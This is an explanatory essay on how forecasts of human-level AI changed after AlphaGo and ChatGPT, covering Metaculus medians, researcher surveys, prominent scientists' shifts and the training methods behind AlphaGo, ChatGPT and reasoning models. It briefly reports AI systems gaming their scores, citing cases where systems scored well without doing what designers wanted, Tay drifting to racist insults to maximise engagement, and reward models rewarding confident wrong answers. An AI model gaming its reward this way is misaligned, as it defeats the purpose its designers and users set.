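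Several sources recorded the Metaculus medians as they changed. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives figures for early 2020, spring 2022 and the weeks after GPT-4. Commenters on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) looked up other figures, and a blogger kept updating *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) with the latest date. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) records both medians on 31 October 2022, thirty days before ChatGPT's release. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) records them ten days after GPT-4's release.

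| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | DALL-E 2, PaLM, Chinchilla |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | | |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | ChatGPT |
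| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | GPT-4 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | |

Between March 2022 and the spring of 2023, the median forecast for weak AGI fell by almost 17 years, and more than four fifths of the fall came before November 2022. The median forecast for strong AGI fell by about 26 years, and about two thirds of that fall came before November.

Counting in years exaggerates the earlier change, because a date that is already close can't move much closer. Another measure is the proportion by which forecasters' expected wait shrank. For weak AGI, the wait fell from about twenty years to about six before ChatGPT, and then to less than three. For strong AGI, it fell by about half before ChatGPT, from 35 years to about 17 by October 2022, and by about half again afterward, to between eight and nine.

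### What happened in the spring of 2022?

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), linked the April fall to three announcements. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions, and Google presented PaLM, a very large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently, and that a small change of method would give better results for the same computing power. Alexander was puzzled that forecasters had cut the remaining wait in half, because the three did not seem to him bigger advances than the original DALL-E or GPT-3.

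He suspected some of it was social. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a despairing essay about AI at the start of the month. The essay upset people, though it contained no new argument about dates. The group of forecasters was also changing. One commenter on Leong's 2022 post counted about 60 new forecasters in a few days, an increase of a fifth. Another, Basil Halperin, asked whether the old forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter forecasts had joined them, which can't be determined from the published median.

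But newcomers probably don't explain the whole fall. On a Metaculus (2020) question, users guessed what date for AGI the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, after the first sharp fall, the median guess was May 2035. The top forecasters gave an even earlier date, June 2030, though ChatGPT's release was still five months away.

Other careful forecasters moved in the same year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had estimated in 2020 that AI able to transform the economy would become possible and affordable by about 2050. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023), written in November 2022, notes that she had shortened her median timeline by ten years that year. Roser thought the public and the big institutions had not caught up with forecasts like hers.

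Metaculus forecasts swung widely in 2020 and 2021, which is a reason not to trust small movements there. The median date for weak AGI had dropped from 2050 to 2032 by August 2020, after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which most of the public hardly noticed. It then rose to 2047 by October 2021, although nobody had found GPT-3 to be worse than it looked. A commenter guessed that forecasters had grown tired of waiting for GPT-4. Only about 20 people had answered at the beginning, so a few new forecasters could have moved the median by years.

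Weak AGI is also an easier milestone than it sounds. Ryan Carey, another commenter, pointed out that AI had almost solved the four tasks already, and that a system could do all of them without being able to automate all human work. Forecasts of weak AGI are therefore better evidence of what people expected from the next few models than of when they expected machines to match people at most things.

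Metaculus users are not typical even of good forecasters. In the tournament that Hadshar described, superforecasters predicted when AI would reach a milestone harder than weak AGI but easier than strong AGI. Their median was 2060 on a day when the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. The superforecasters had good records on politics and economics, but most had no special interest in AI. The spring of 2022 mainly shocked people who read about new models as soon as they came out.

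### The fifteen weeks before GPT-4

To separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's, we need forecasts made between their releases on 30 November 2022 and 14 March 2023. There are only a few, and they conflict.

At the end of October 2022, the median forecast for weak AGI was some time in 2028. On 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT's release, it was October 2027, so it had moved earlier by fourteen months at most, and perhaps by only two or three. The median for strong AGI was 2039 in a review by the research group Epoch AI, apparently from January 2023. That was only a year earlier than it had been before ChatGPT. By 24 March it was about 2033, and soon afterwards October 2031. Most of the drop after ChatGPT's release therefore seems to have come between January and the weeks after GPT-4's release.

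GPT-4 is the obvious cause, but not the only possible one. Microsoft had put a chatbot based on an early GPT-4 into Bing in February, and ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly. The figures were also noisy. In a discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, people plotted the whole history of forecasts on the strong AGI question and disagreed about its shape. One saw a fall that began in about December 2021, before any of the models usually given as the reason. Another saw a steep drop in early 2022, then a fairly flat but noisy line.

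The best evidence that ChatGPT moved skilled forecasters before GPT-4 comes from Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with an excellent record. On 21 January 2023, its members gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, these estimates put AGI considerably earlier than the team's 2022 estimates. ChatGPT was the best-known AI release between the two sets of estimates, but there were others, such as Cicero, a Meta program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy well.

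The superforecasters from the tournament apparently did not react the same way. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, they gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI would be able to replace human labour, or have a comparably large effect, by 2070. They had not answered the same question before ChatGPT, so their earlier estimates may have been even lower. But many hobbyist forecasters evidently saw ChatGPT and still thought AGI very unlikely in the next few decades.

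The shock of GPT-4 depended partly on ChatGPT. People already used ChatGPT, and those who paid for it could compare the new model with the old one on the day it came out. They were impressed in part by the speed of the improvement, which they could judge only because they knew ChatGPT.

### AI researchers moved later

Researchers' forecasts had not shortened as much as Metaculus's did in the spring of 2022. AI Impacts ran its second survey from June to August, according to Our World in Data's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), when DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla were a few months old. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, only one year earlier than in the survey after AlphaGo. Roser's chart of the answers includes 356 people.

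*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The 1,714 who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a combined date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. The date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

The timing makes ChatGPT a more plausible cause here than it is for the fall on Metaculus, because the earlier releases had left the researchers' forecasts almost unchanged. But the survey results can't separate its effect from those of other events between the two surveys. OpenAI also released GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude. Two famous open letters appeared, and governments started to discuss regulation. Some researchers may also have taken a year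 to absorb what they had seen in the spring of 2022. Nobody surveyed them again in January or February 2023, when their answers would have been most useful.

The shift probably did not come from a change in the sample. The organisers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but found that this made little difference to the answers. As in 2016, the wording of the questions mattered much more. Researchers asked for a year put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Both figures were below the previous year's combined figure of 37, so the shift appears with either wording. Only 15% of those invited replied, and the people most excited or worried by the events of 2023 may have been more likely to answer.

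Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Faster expected progress on these tasks therefore doesn't explain the new HLMI date. Researchers may have generalized from a few impressive performances to machines in general, which is the inference an AGI Sputnik moment requires. Or the HLMI question may be so hard to answer that the mood in a given year can shift the result by a decade.

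They were also slow to revise forecasts they could have checked. In 2022, as 80,000 Hours pointed out, they expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023 they changed this to 2025, though AI could arguably do it already.

The forecast dates shifted, but most of the researchers' other views about advanced AI stayed the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within two years of HLMI. The median estimate for human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, in both 2022 and 2023. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

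The 44-year gap between Asian and North American respondents in 2016 seems to have narrowed. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else did. If AlphaGo shortened forecasts in Asia, the rest of the world may have been catching up after ChatGPT. The two comparisons use different groups, though, and the original gap may have been partly due to chance.

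### Three scientists who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews that spring, he mentioned that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain. He had also come to believe that digital machines have a better way of learning than brains do, because many copies of a model can instantly share what each has learned. PaLM dates from April 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so ChatGPT was at most one of several influences on him.

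Hinton had been much more cautious after AlphaGo. In March 2016 he told the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* that human-level AI was more than five years away, and declined to predict anything beyond that. He did believe that neural networks could learn language. According to a book excerpt by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026), Hinton said in a lecture two years later that language systems worked much better when nobody built any knowledge of language into them. By 2023 he had changed his mind about how soon such systems would become very capable.

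Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton, tied his change of view most directly to ChatGPT. He said he realized in the months after its release that he had badly overestimated how long human-level AI would take. He had thought it might take decades or even centuries, but in 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years. In January 2016, the week DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, he had played down fears of dangerously intelligent machines in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.

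Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the only one of the three who said Go helped change his mind. In a podcast in the summer of 2023, he said his beliefs about the mind had collapsed as machines reached one supposedly distant goal after another, starting with Deep Blue's victory at chess and continuing with Go, translation and answers to difficult questions in ordinary language. He probably made the change sound more gradual than it was. Go may have prepared him for it, but only language models brought it about. In 2018, two years after the Seoul match, he wrote a long article on how little Google's translation program understood, and in June 2022 he argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about.

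These accounts are useful evidence of what each man thought had changed his mind. They can't show how common such changes were, since they drew attention because they were unusual. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the same systems and did not change his mind.

### Letters, a poll and a summit

The best-known public appeal about AI in 2023 was an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published it on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

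In a YouGov poll of 3 April, which a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* cited, 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The poll came twelve days after a widely reported letter, and without a similar poll from the autumn of 2022, we can't tell how much of the concern was new. The researchers' own estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise that year, so the letters do not seem to reflect a general increase in alarm among them.

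On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government brought together ministers, scientists and company heads at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. No government called a comparable meeting after AlphaGo in 2016, and the White House concluded that year that worries about superintelligent AI should have little influence on policy.

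Even so, the declaration did not give a date for AGI or commit anyone to believing it was near. A government can worry that the next model could help a terrorist without expecting machines to match people at most work. Some of the regulation was also already under way. The European Union's member governments agreed their version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and it included provisions on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added much more on large models the following June.

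Politicians outside East Asia began to treat general AI as a serious subject in 2023. ChatGPT very likely gave the letters a much larger audience than they would have had a year earlier. But the March letter was a reaction to GPT-4, and by the time of the summit officials had a year of releases to consider.

### The case that ChatGPT was weak evidence

Gary Marcus, who had earlier criticised DeepMind's claims for AlphaGo Zero, told the *New York Times* two weeks after ChatGPT's release that it made for "nifty" demonstrations but was unreliable, made things up and did not understand the physical world or other people's minds. On Christmas Day he published seven predictions about GPT-4, which he reprinted in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (Marcus, 2025). He expected GPT-4 to make stupid, unpredictable errors, to invent facts fluently, and to be too unreliable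 to connect to other software. He also predicted that it would not be AGI. He thought larger models would help up to a point, but that AGI would need more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning.

LeCun objected on different grounds in January 2023, saying that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative technically because other laboratories had similar models and OpenAI had mainly put the parts together well. He also thought that a system trained on text would lack the knowledge of the physical world that a baby or a cat gets by watching it. Soon afterwards he called large language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI.

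LeCun's point about innovation fits what happened on Metaculus. People who followed the field already knew roughly what such models could do, so ChatGPT was weak evidence for them, and in the first nine days they changed their forecasts for weak AGI by at most a little over a year. Someone who had never used a language model learned much more from it and could reasonably change their mind by more than an expert did.

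Marcus's short-term predictions were mostly right. GPT-4 did invent facts and make odd mistakes, and it wasn't AGI. On the third anniversary of ChatGPT, he went much further and called it "a trillion dollar experiment that has failed". He thought scaling had largely reached its limits and demand was already weakening.

That verdict now looks wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus had listed mathematical reasoning among the things models would keep getting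 wrong, and he still cited it as a weakness in 2025.

Other parts of the sceptics' case are still open. The systems of 2026 are more than larger versions of ChatGPT. Todd attributes progress to training on more text, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents. So Marcus can still argue that predicting text alone would not have been enough, though he was wrong about how far the whole approach could go. Success in mathematics also doesn't settle LeCun's point about the physical world, and 80,000 Hours still described robotics as lagging. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world.

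### Where forecasts stand in 2026

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AGI and had argued in March 2025 that it might well arrive by 2030, reviewed eighteen months of AI forecasts. He found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had underestimated it too. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

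Researchers continued to underestimate AI progress after ChatGPT, most of all in mathematics. In December 2024, two years after its release, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. The estimate in the 2023 survey was about 2050, 27 years away, so another year of progress had not brought the expected date any closer. AI reached the milestone less than two years after the 2024 survey.

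Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong. Another comparison by Epoch AI covered forecasts for 2025 from people who follow AI closely. They expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on several other tests and clearly too low on one, a test of hacking skills. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated public attention to AI. Their median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

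In February 2026, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was 2033. 80,000 Hours noted that this was two years later than it had been a year before. Metaculus forecasters, who had moved first and furthest in 2022, gave a slightly later date in early 2026 than in the weeks after GPT-4, even though much better models had come out since.

The most confident forecasts are now for 2027. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report*, published on 8 October 2026, with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), complained that Benaich had not defined AGI, so nobody will be able to judge whether he was right. In November the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an update. According to its title, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), an "intelligence explosion" will probably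 happen in 2027 after all. The phrase means a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

A larger panel of experts remains far from that, with a median AGI date of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. According to Lee, the panel used "AGI" to mean AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. This should be easier to reach than HLMI, yet the panel's date is three years later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. However, the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, four months before AI solved the Millennium Prize problem.

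## How much of the difference comes from generality?

AlphaGo could only play Go, while ChatGPT could attempt almost any task someone could describe in writing, so ChatGPT looked like a much bigger step towards AGI. This is a good reason for ChatGPT to have moved forecasts more, but it is weaker than it first appears, because the methods behind AlphaGo were far more general than the program itself and ChatGPT did many of its tasks badly.

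### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every possible game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that examines very few of them. It relies on neural networks, large mathematical functions that engineers adjust, example by example, until the outputs are right.

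DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, to predict human players' next moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier one.

A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the copy's moves slightly more likely if it had won and slightly less likely if it had lost. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network did not look ahead.

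The third part, a value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind's first attempt failed because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended instead of learning to judge positions. The team solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which explores a branching set of possible continuations. It played out a great many imagined games from the current position. At each step it chose the move *a* with the highest value of

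Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here *s* is the position on the board and *a* is a possible move. Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the imagined games that went through that move, P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The term u is a bonus for moves that a strong human might well play but that the search has not yet explored much. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. The first starts with four times the bonus, but once the search has tried it three times and the other not at all, the two bonuses are equal. As the search tries a move more often, the bonus shrinks and the move's average result matters more.

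When a simulated game reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways. The value network estimated the outcome, and a much faster, cruder policy played the game out to the end. AlphaGo used the average of the two results to update Q and N for every move leading to that position. At the end of the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

The search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human games, than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the network to pick the single best one. Self-play was more useful for generating the games used to train the value network.

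The design helps to explain AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game in Seoul, which commentators thought no human would play. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers looked into the algorithm and put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The move's bonus must have been tiny, so the search probably kept returning to it because the simulated games went well. Lee Sedol said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until he saw that move, which convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Dean, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning at Cornell University, however, considers AlphaGo's parts fairly standard and basically agrees with the DeepMind engineer who called it a very simple program.

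It is reasonable to focus on either AlphaGo's creativity or its components, but the two reactions lead to different forecasts. Someone who has seen a machine be creative may expect other creative machines soon, while a person who knows the components will ask what else they can do. The answer depends on how much those components relied on features specific to Go.

### What Go supplied

AlphaGo's sceptics pointed out that Go suits computers well because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. A program can therefore simulate the game perfectly. Each practice game also ends in a clear win or loss, which gives the training procedure an unambiguous score.

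In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), several researchers doubted that methods relying on these conditions would go far beyond games. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, said all the successes had come in settings a computer could simulate perfectly. A simulator can teach an arm the basics, but it misses the details of how surfaces touch, so the arm needs real-world practice to screw on a bottle cap. Noam Brown, a poker specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information. It is also hard to score a self-driving car, which has to arrive promptly, obey the law and protect life, because nobody can easily write down how much each goal should count.

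Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter eight days after the last game in Seoul, is an example of what can go wrong with a badly chosen score. It was meant to engage people, and in the view of the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. Anyone who compared AlphaGo and Tay that month had good reason to think that machines would master board games long before conversation.

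Some later programs won games without full information. Libratus, a poker program by Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals in January 2017 without seeing their cards. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts how DeepMind's AlphaStar then beat professionals at StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, took longer. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws. It had played 163 million games against itself and used a second network to guess what the hidden pieces were. Hidden information made the problem harder, but all these programs still had a clear score and a game they could easily practise many times.

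### One method, three separate players

In December 2017 DeepMind showed that its method worked for games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, with the same network design and almost the same settings. Chess suits the method less well than Go does. Go's rules are the same all over the board and in every orientation, which fits the way the networks work, whereas in chess a pawn moves only forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and lost none of their 100 games. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

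But DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that played chess could not play Go. Every new game needed its own simulator and training, in which 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated practice games. Gary Marcus also objected, as Canaan and colleagues summarise, that the system could not cope with a variation of its own game without more training, and that it could not learn the rules or the idea of tree search, as people can. DeepMind answered part of this in 2019 with MuZero, which learned for itself how moves changed a game, but each copy still learned only one game.

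AlphaZero was therefore a general method for making narrow systems. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes this line of research as progress from narrow AI towards "somewhat more general intelligence", and the cautious wording seems right. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, makes the stronger claim that AlphaZero could master any two-player game with perfect information. DeepMind had tested it on three, though it would probably have managed many others. Even so, such games are a small part of what people do, and they exclude everyday tasks such as writing a letter.

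### How ChatGPT came to attempt so much

OpenAI first trained a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. The training procedure compares the model's guess with what the writer wrote and adjusts the network slightly. OpenAI did this for about 300 billion tokens with GPT-3 in 2020.

Predicting the next word is close to the first step in AlphaGo's training, where the policy network predicted a human player's next move. A network can predict Go moves well by learning only about Go, but to predict all kinds of writing well, it has to learn grammar, facts, the style of a legal contract, translation and programming, because each of these helps predict the next word in some texts.

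A model trained only in this way continues text, even when the continuation doesn't help the user. If a user types a question, it may reply with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. OpenAI therefore trained it further. People wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate the assistant. Then people ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

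The further training probably added little knowledge, but it made the model much easier to use. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI tried the method on GPT-3 and smaller models. People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Both companies used imitation, reinforcement learning and a network that evaluated results, but they measured success very differently. In Go, the rules determine who has won. ChatGPT's reward model only estimates what people would approve of, and people often approve of confident answers that are wrong.

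ChatGPT could attempt thousands of tasks mainly because users could give it written instructions instead of retraining it. Engineers had to encode the board and the moves, build a simulator and train a new network before AlphaZero could play a new game, whereas a ChatGPT user only had to describe the new task. The instructions, the material and the answer were all text, and people had already written about almost everything that office workers do.

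### How large an update did each deserve?

The argument from generality is that ChatGPT was stronger evidence about human-level AI than AlphaGo was. The strength of evidence can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

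Suppose that at the start of 2016 someone gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 4. The ratios below are illustrative.

| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before either event | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| After AlphaGo, with a ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | About 27% |
| After ChatGPT, with a further ratio of 4 | 6 to 4 | 60% |

Somebody who ignored AlphaGo and gave ChatGPT a ratio of 4 would end at 50%.

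A ratio of 1.5 would be right for AlphaGo if, for example, such an early win had a 30% chance in a world where human-level AI was coming by 2036 and a 20% chance in a world where it was not. The chances are close because a rich company with a perfect simulator and a clear score could beat the Go champion in either world. The first is somewhat higher because an early win is more likely if learning methods in general are improving fast.

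A ratio of 4 needs a bigger contrast, such as 40% against 10%. This makes sense to someone who thinks that if human-level AI were still far off, the AI of 2022 would have been separate systems for translation, programming and essays rather than one that attempted all three. A sceptic such as Marcus could reply that a good imitation of human writing might appear long before real understanding, and choose 1.5 again, which would make the final probability 36%.

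The ratio for ChatGPT should count only what was new, which was less for someone who had already used GPT-3. AlphaGo and ChatGPT also had causes in common, such as larger neural networks and cheaper computing power, so the ratio for ChatGPT should be calculated for someone who has already taken AlphaGo into account. That ratio may be lower than the one for ChatGPT alone.

Some people changed their minds by much more than this. If Yoshua Bengio once put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 20%, which is only a guess, he would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 36 to reach the 90% he gave in 2023. One chatbot hardly justifies that large a change, however general it is, so he more likely decided that his whole view of the problem had been wrong.

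Surveys of AI researchers offer some support for the idea that generality explains the difference. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by much more than their dates for particular tasks, as we would expect if breadth had impressed them more than skill at any one task.

### Breadth without much depth

An AGI would have to do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. AlphaGo reached that standard in one task, while ChatGPT attempted many but fell well short of it. In its early months, ChatGPT could explain the rules of chess and then make an illegal move, and it cited books and articles that did not exist.

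A person who writes clearly about the law usually knows some law, so people tend to overrate a system like ChatGPT when it writes clearly. Canaan and colleagues cite a similar warning by the AI researcher Mike Cook that OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota 2 were so good at team fights that they could seem more competent overall than they were.

IBM's Watson had already raised hopes of this kind. In 2011 it beat the champion Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues use wordplay and cover many subjects. It seemed to have the clerical skills that people use in many jobs. But in 2018 Quanta Magazine reported that Watson's successor for planning cancer treatment was running into difficulty. Bengio explained that the quiz questions needed little common sense and that understanding a medical article was much harder. In 2022, anyone who remembered Watson had a reason to choose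 a lower ratio for ChatGPT.

Still, Watson gave short answers to one type of question, while ChatGPT could do far more. ChatGPT also improved quickly without becoming narrower. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom tenth. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the top-tenth figure overstated GPT-4's performance, but GPT-4 was clearly much better than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the exam.

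Some of the ratio of 4 may therefore be due to GPT-4. A person who assigned a ratio of 2 to ChatGPT in November 2022 and another 2 to GPT-4 in March 2023 would end at the same 60%. This split would fit the Metaculus forecasts for strong AGI, which seem to have moved more after GPT-4 than in ChatGPT's first weeks.

### AlphaGo's method comes back

Reinforcement learning played a fairly small part in making ChatGPT, but it became much more important in later models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which write out many steps before they answer. OpenAI reported that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each answer.

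In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. Its researchers gave a language model mathematics and programming problems, without worked solutions to copy, and rewarded it when an automatic check found the answer correct. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes today's leading models as trained in the same general order, first on vast amounts of internet data and then with reinforcement learning for skills such as mathematics and coding.

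Reinforcement learning can make a system better than the people it first imitated. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, describing how AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days without human games. It rediscovered the standard corner patterns that Go players had refined over centuries, then dropped some for its own, which professionals now study. A model that only predicts human writing gets no reward for an answer better than the one the writer gave.

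Mathematics and programming suit the method because they resemble Go. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof, applies fixed rules regardless of how convincing the proof sounds. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search methods, and together with a geometry program it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. He adds that Gemini, Google's general model, used an approach inspired by AlphaGo to reach gold-medal standard in 2025. He has an obvious interest in tracing these results to his own company's program, but AlphaProof's connection to it is clear from how it works. Dean also returned to AlphaGo in a week when people were thinking about AI for mathematics.

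Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Noam Brown, connects AlphaGo's search during play with the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. In Go, searching before each move made a program much stronger than its policy network alone. Brown had stressed the problem of hidden information in 2018, and by the time of the talk he had moved from poker to language models.

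DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but gave up on it. A piece of text can be continued in vastly more ways than there are moves in a Go position, and the researchers could not train a good enough value network to guide the search. Reinforcement learning also still depends on a reliable score. In several of the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, AI systems scored well without doing what their designers wanted. Nobody has a way to judge teaching or management that is as reliable as the rules of Go.

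### Did observers in 2016 update too little?

In hindsight, AlphaGo was better evidence about general AI than most researchers took it to be. They saw a narrow program, but part of its method became one of the main ways to improve general systems. A few people closest to the work had hoped for something like this. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that the program gave hope of human-level performance in other fields that had seemed intractable. They noted that Monte Carlo tree search, the previous breakthrough in Go, had already spread to planning and scheduling. In 2018, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the paper who was by then research director of OpenAI, suggested to Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning and self-play might help train dialogue systems.

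But we should judge a forecast by what people could know when they made it. A program can learn a game by starting with random moves against itself, because it still wins half the time. If a network writes random letters, it will practically never prove a theorem, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. The method worked on language models because they already got some answers right. In 2016 nobody had a system that broad, and nothing about AlphaGo suggested that anyone was about to build one. An observer would have had to guess the most important development of the next few years to raise AlphaGo's ratio from 1.5 to 3, and the probability from 20% to 43%.

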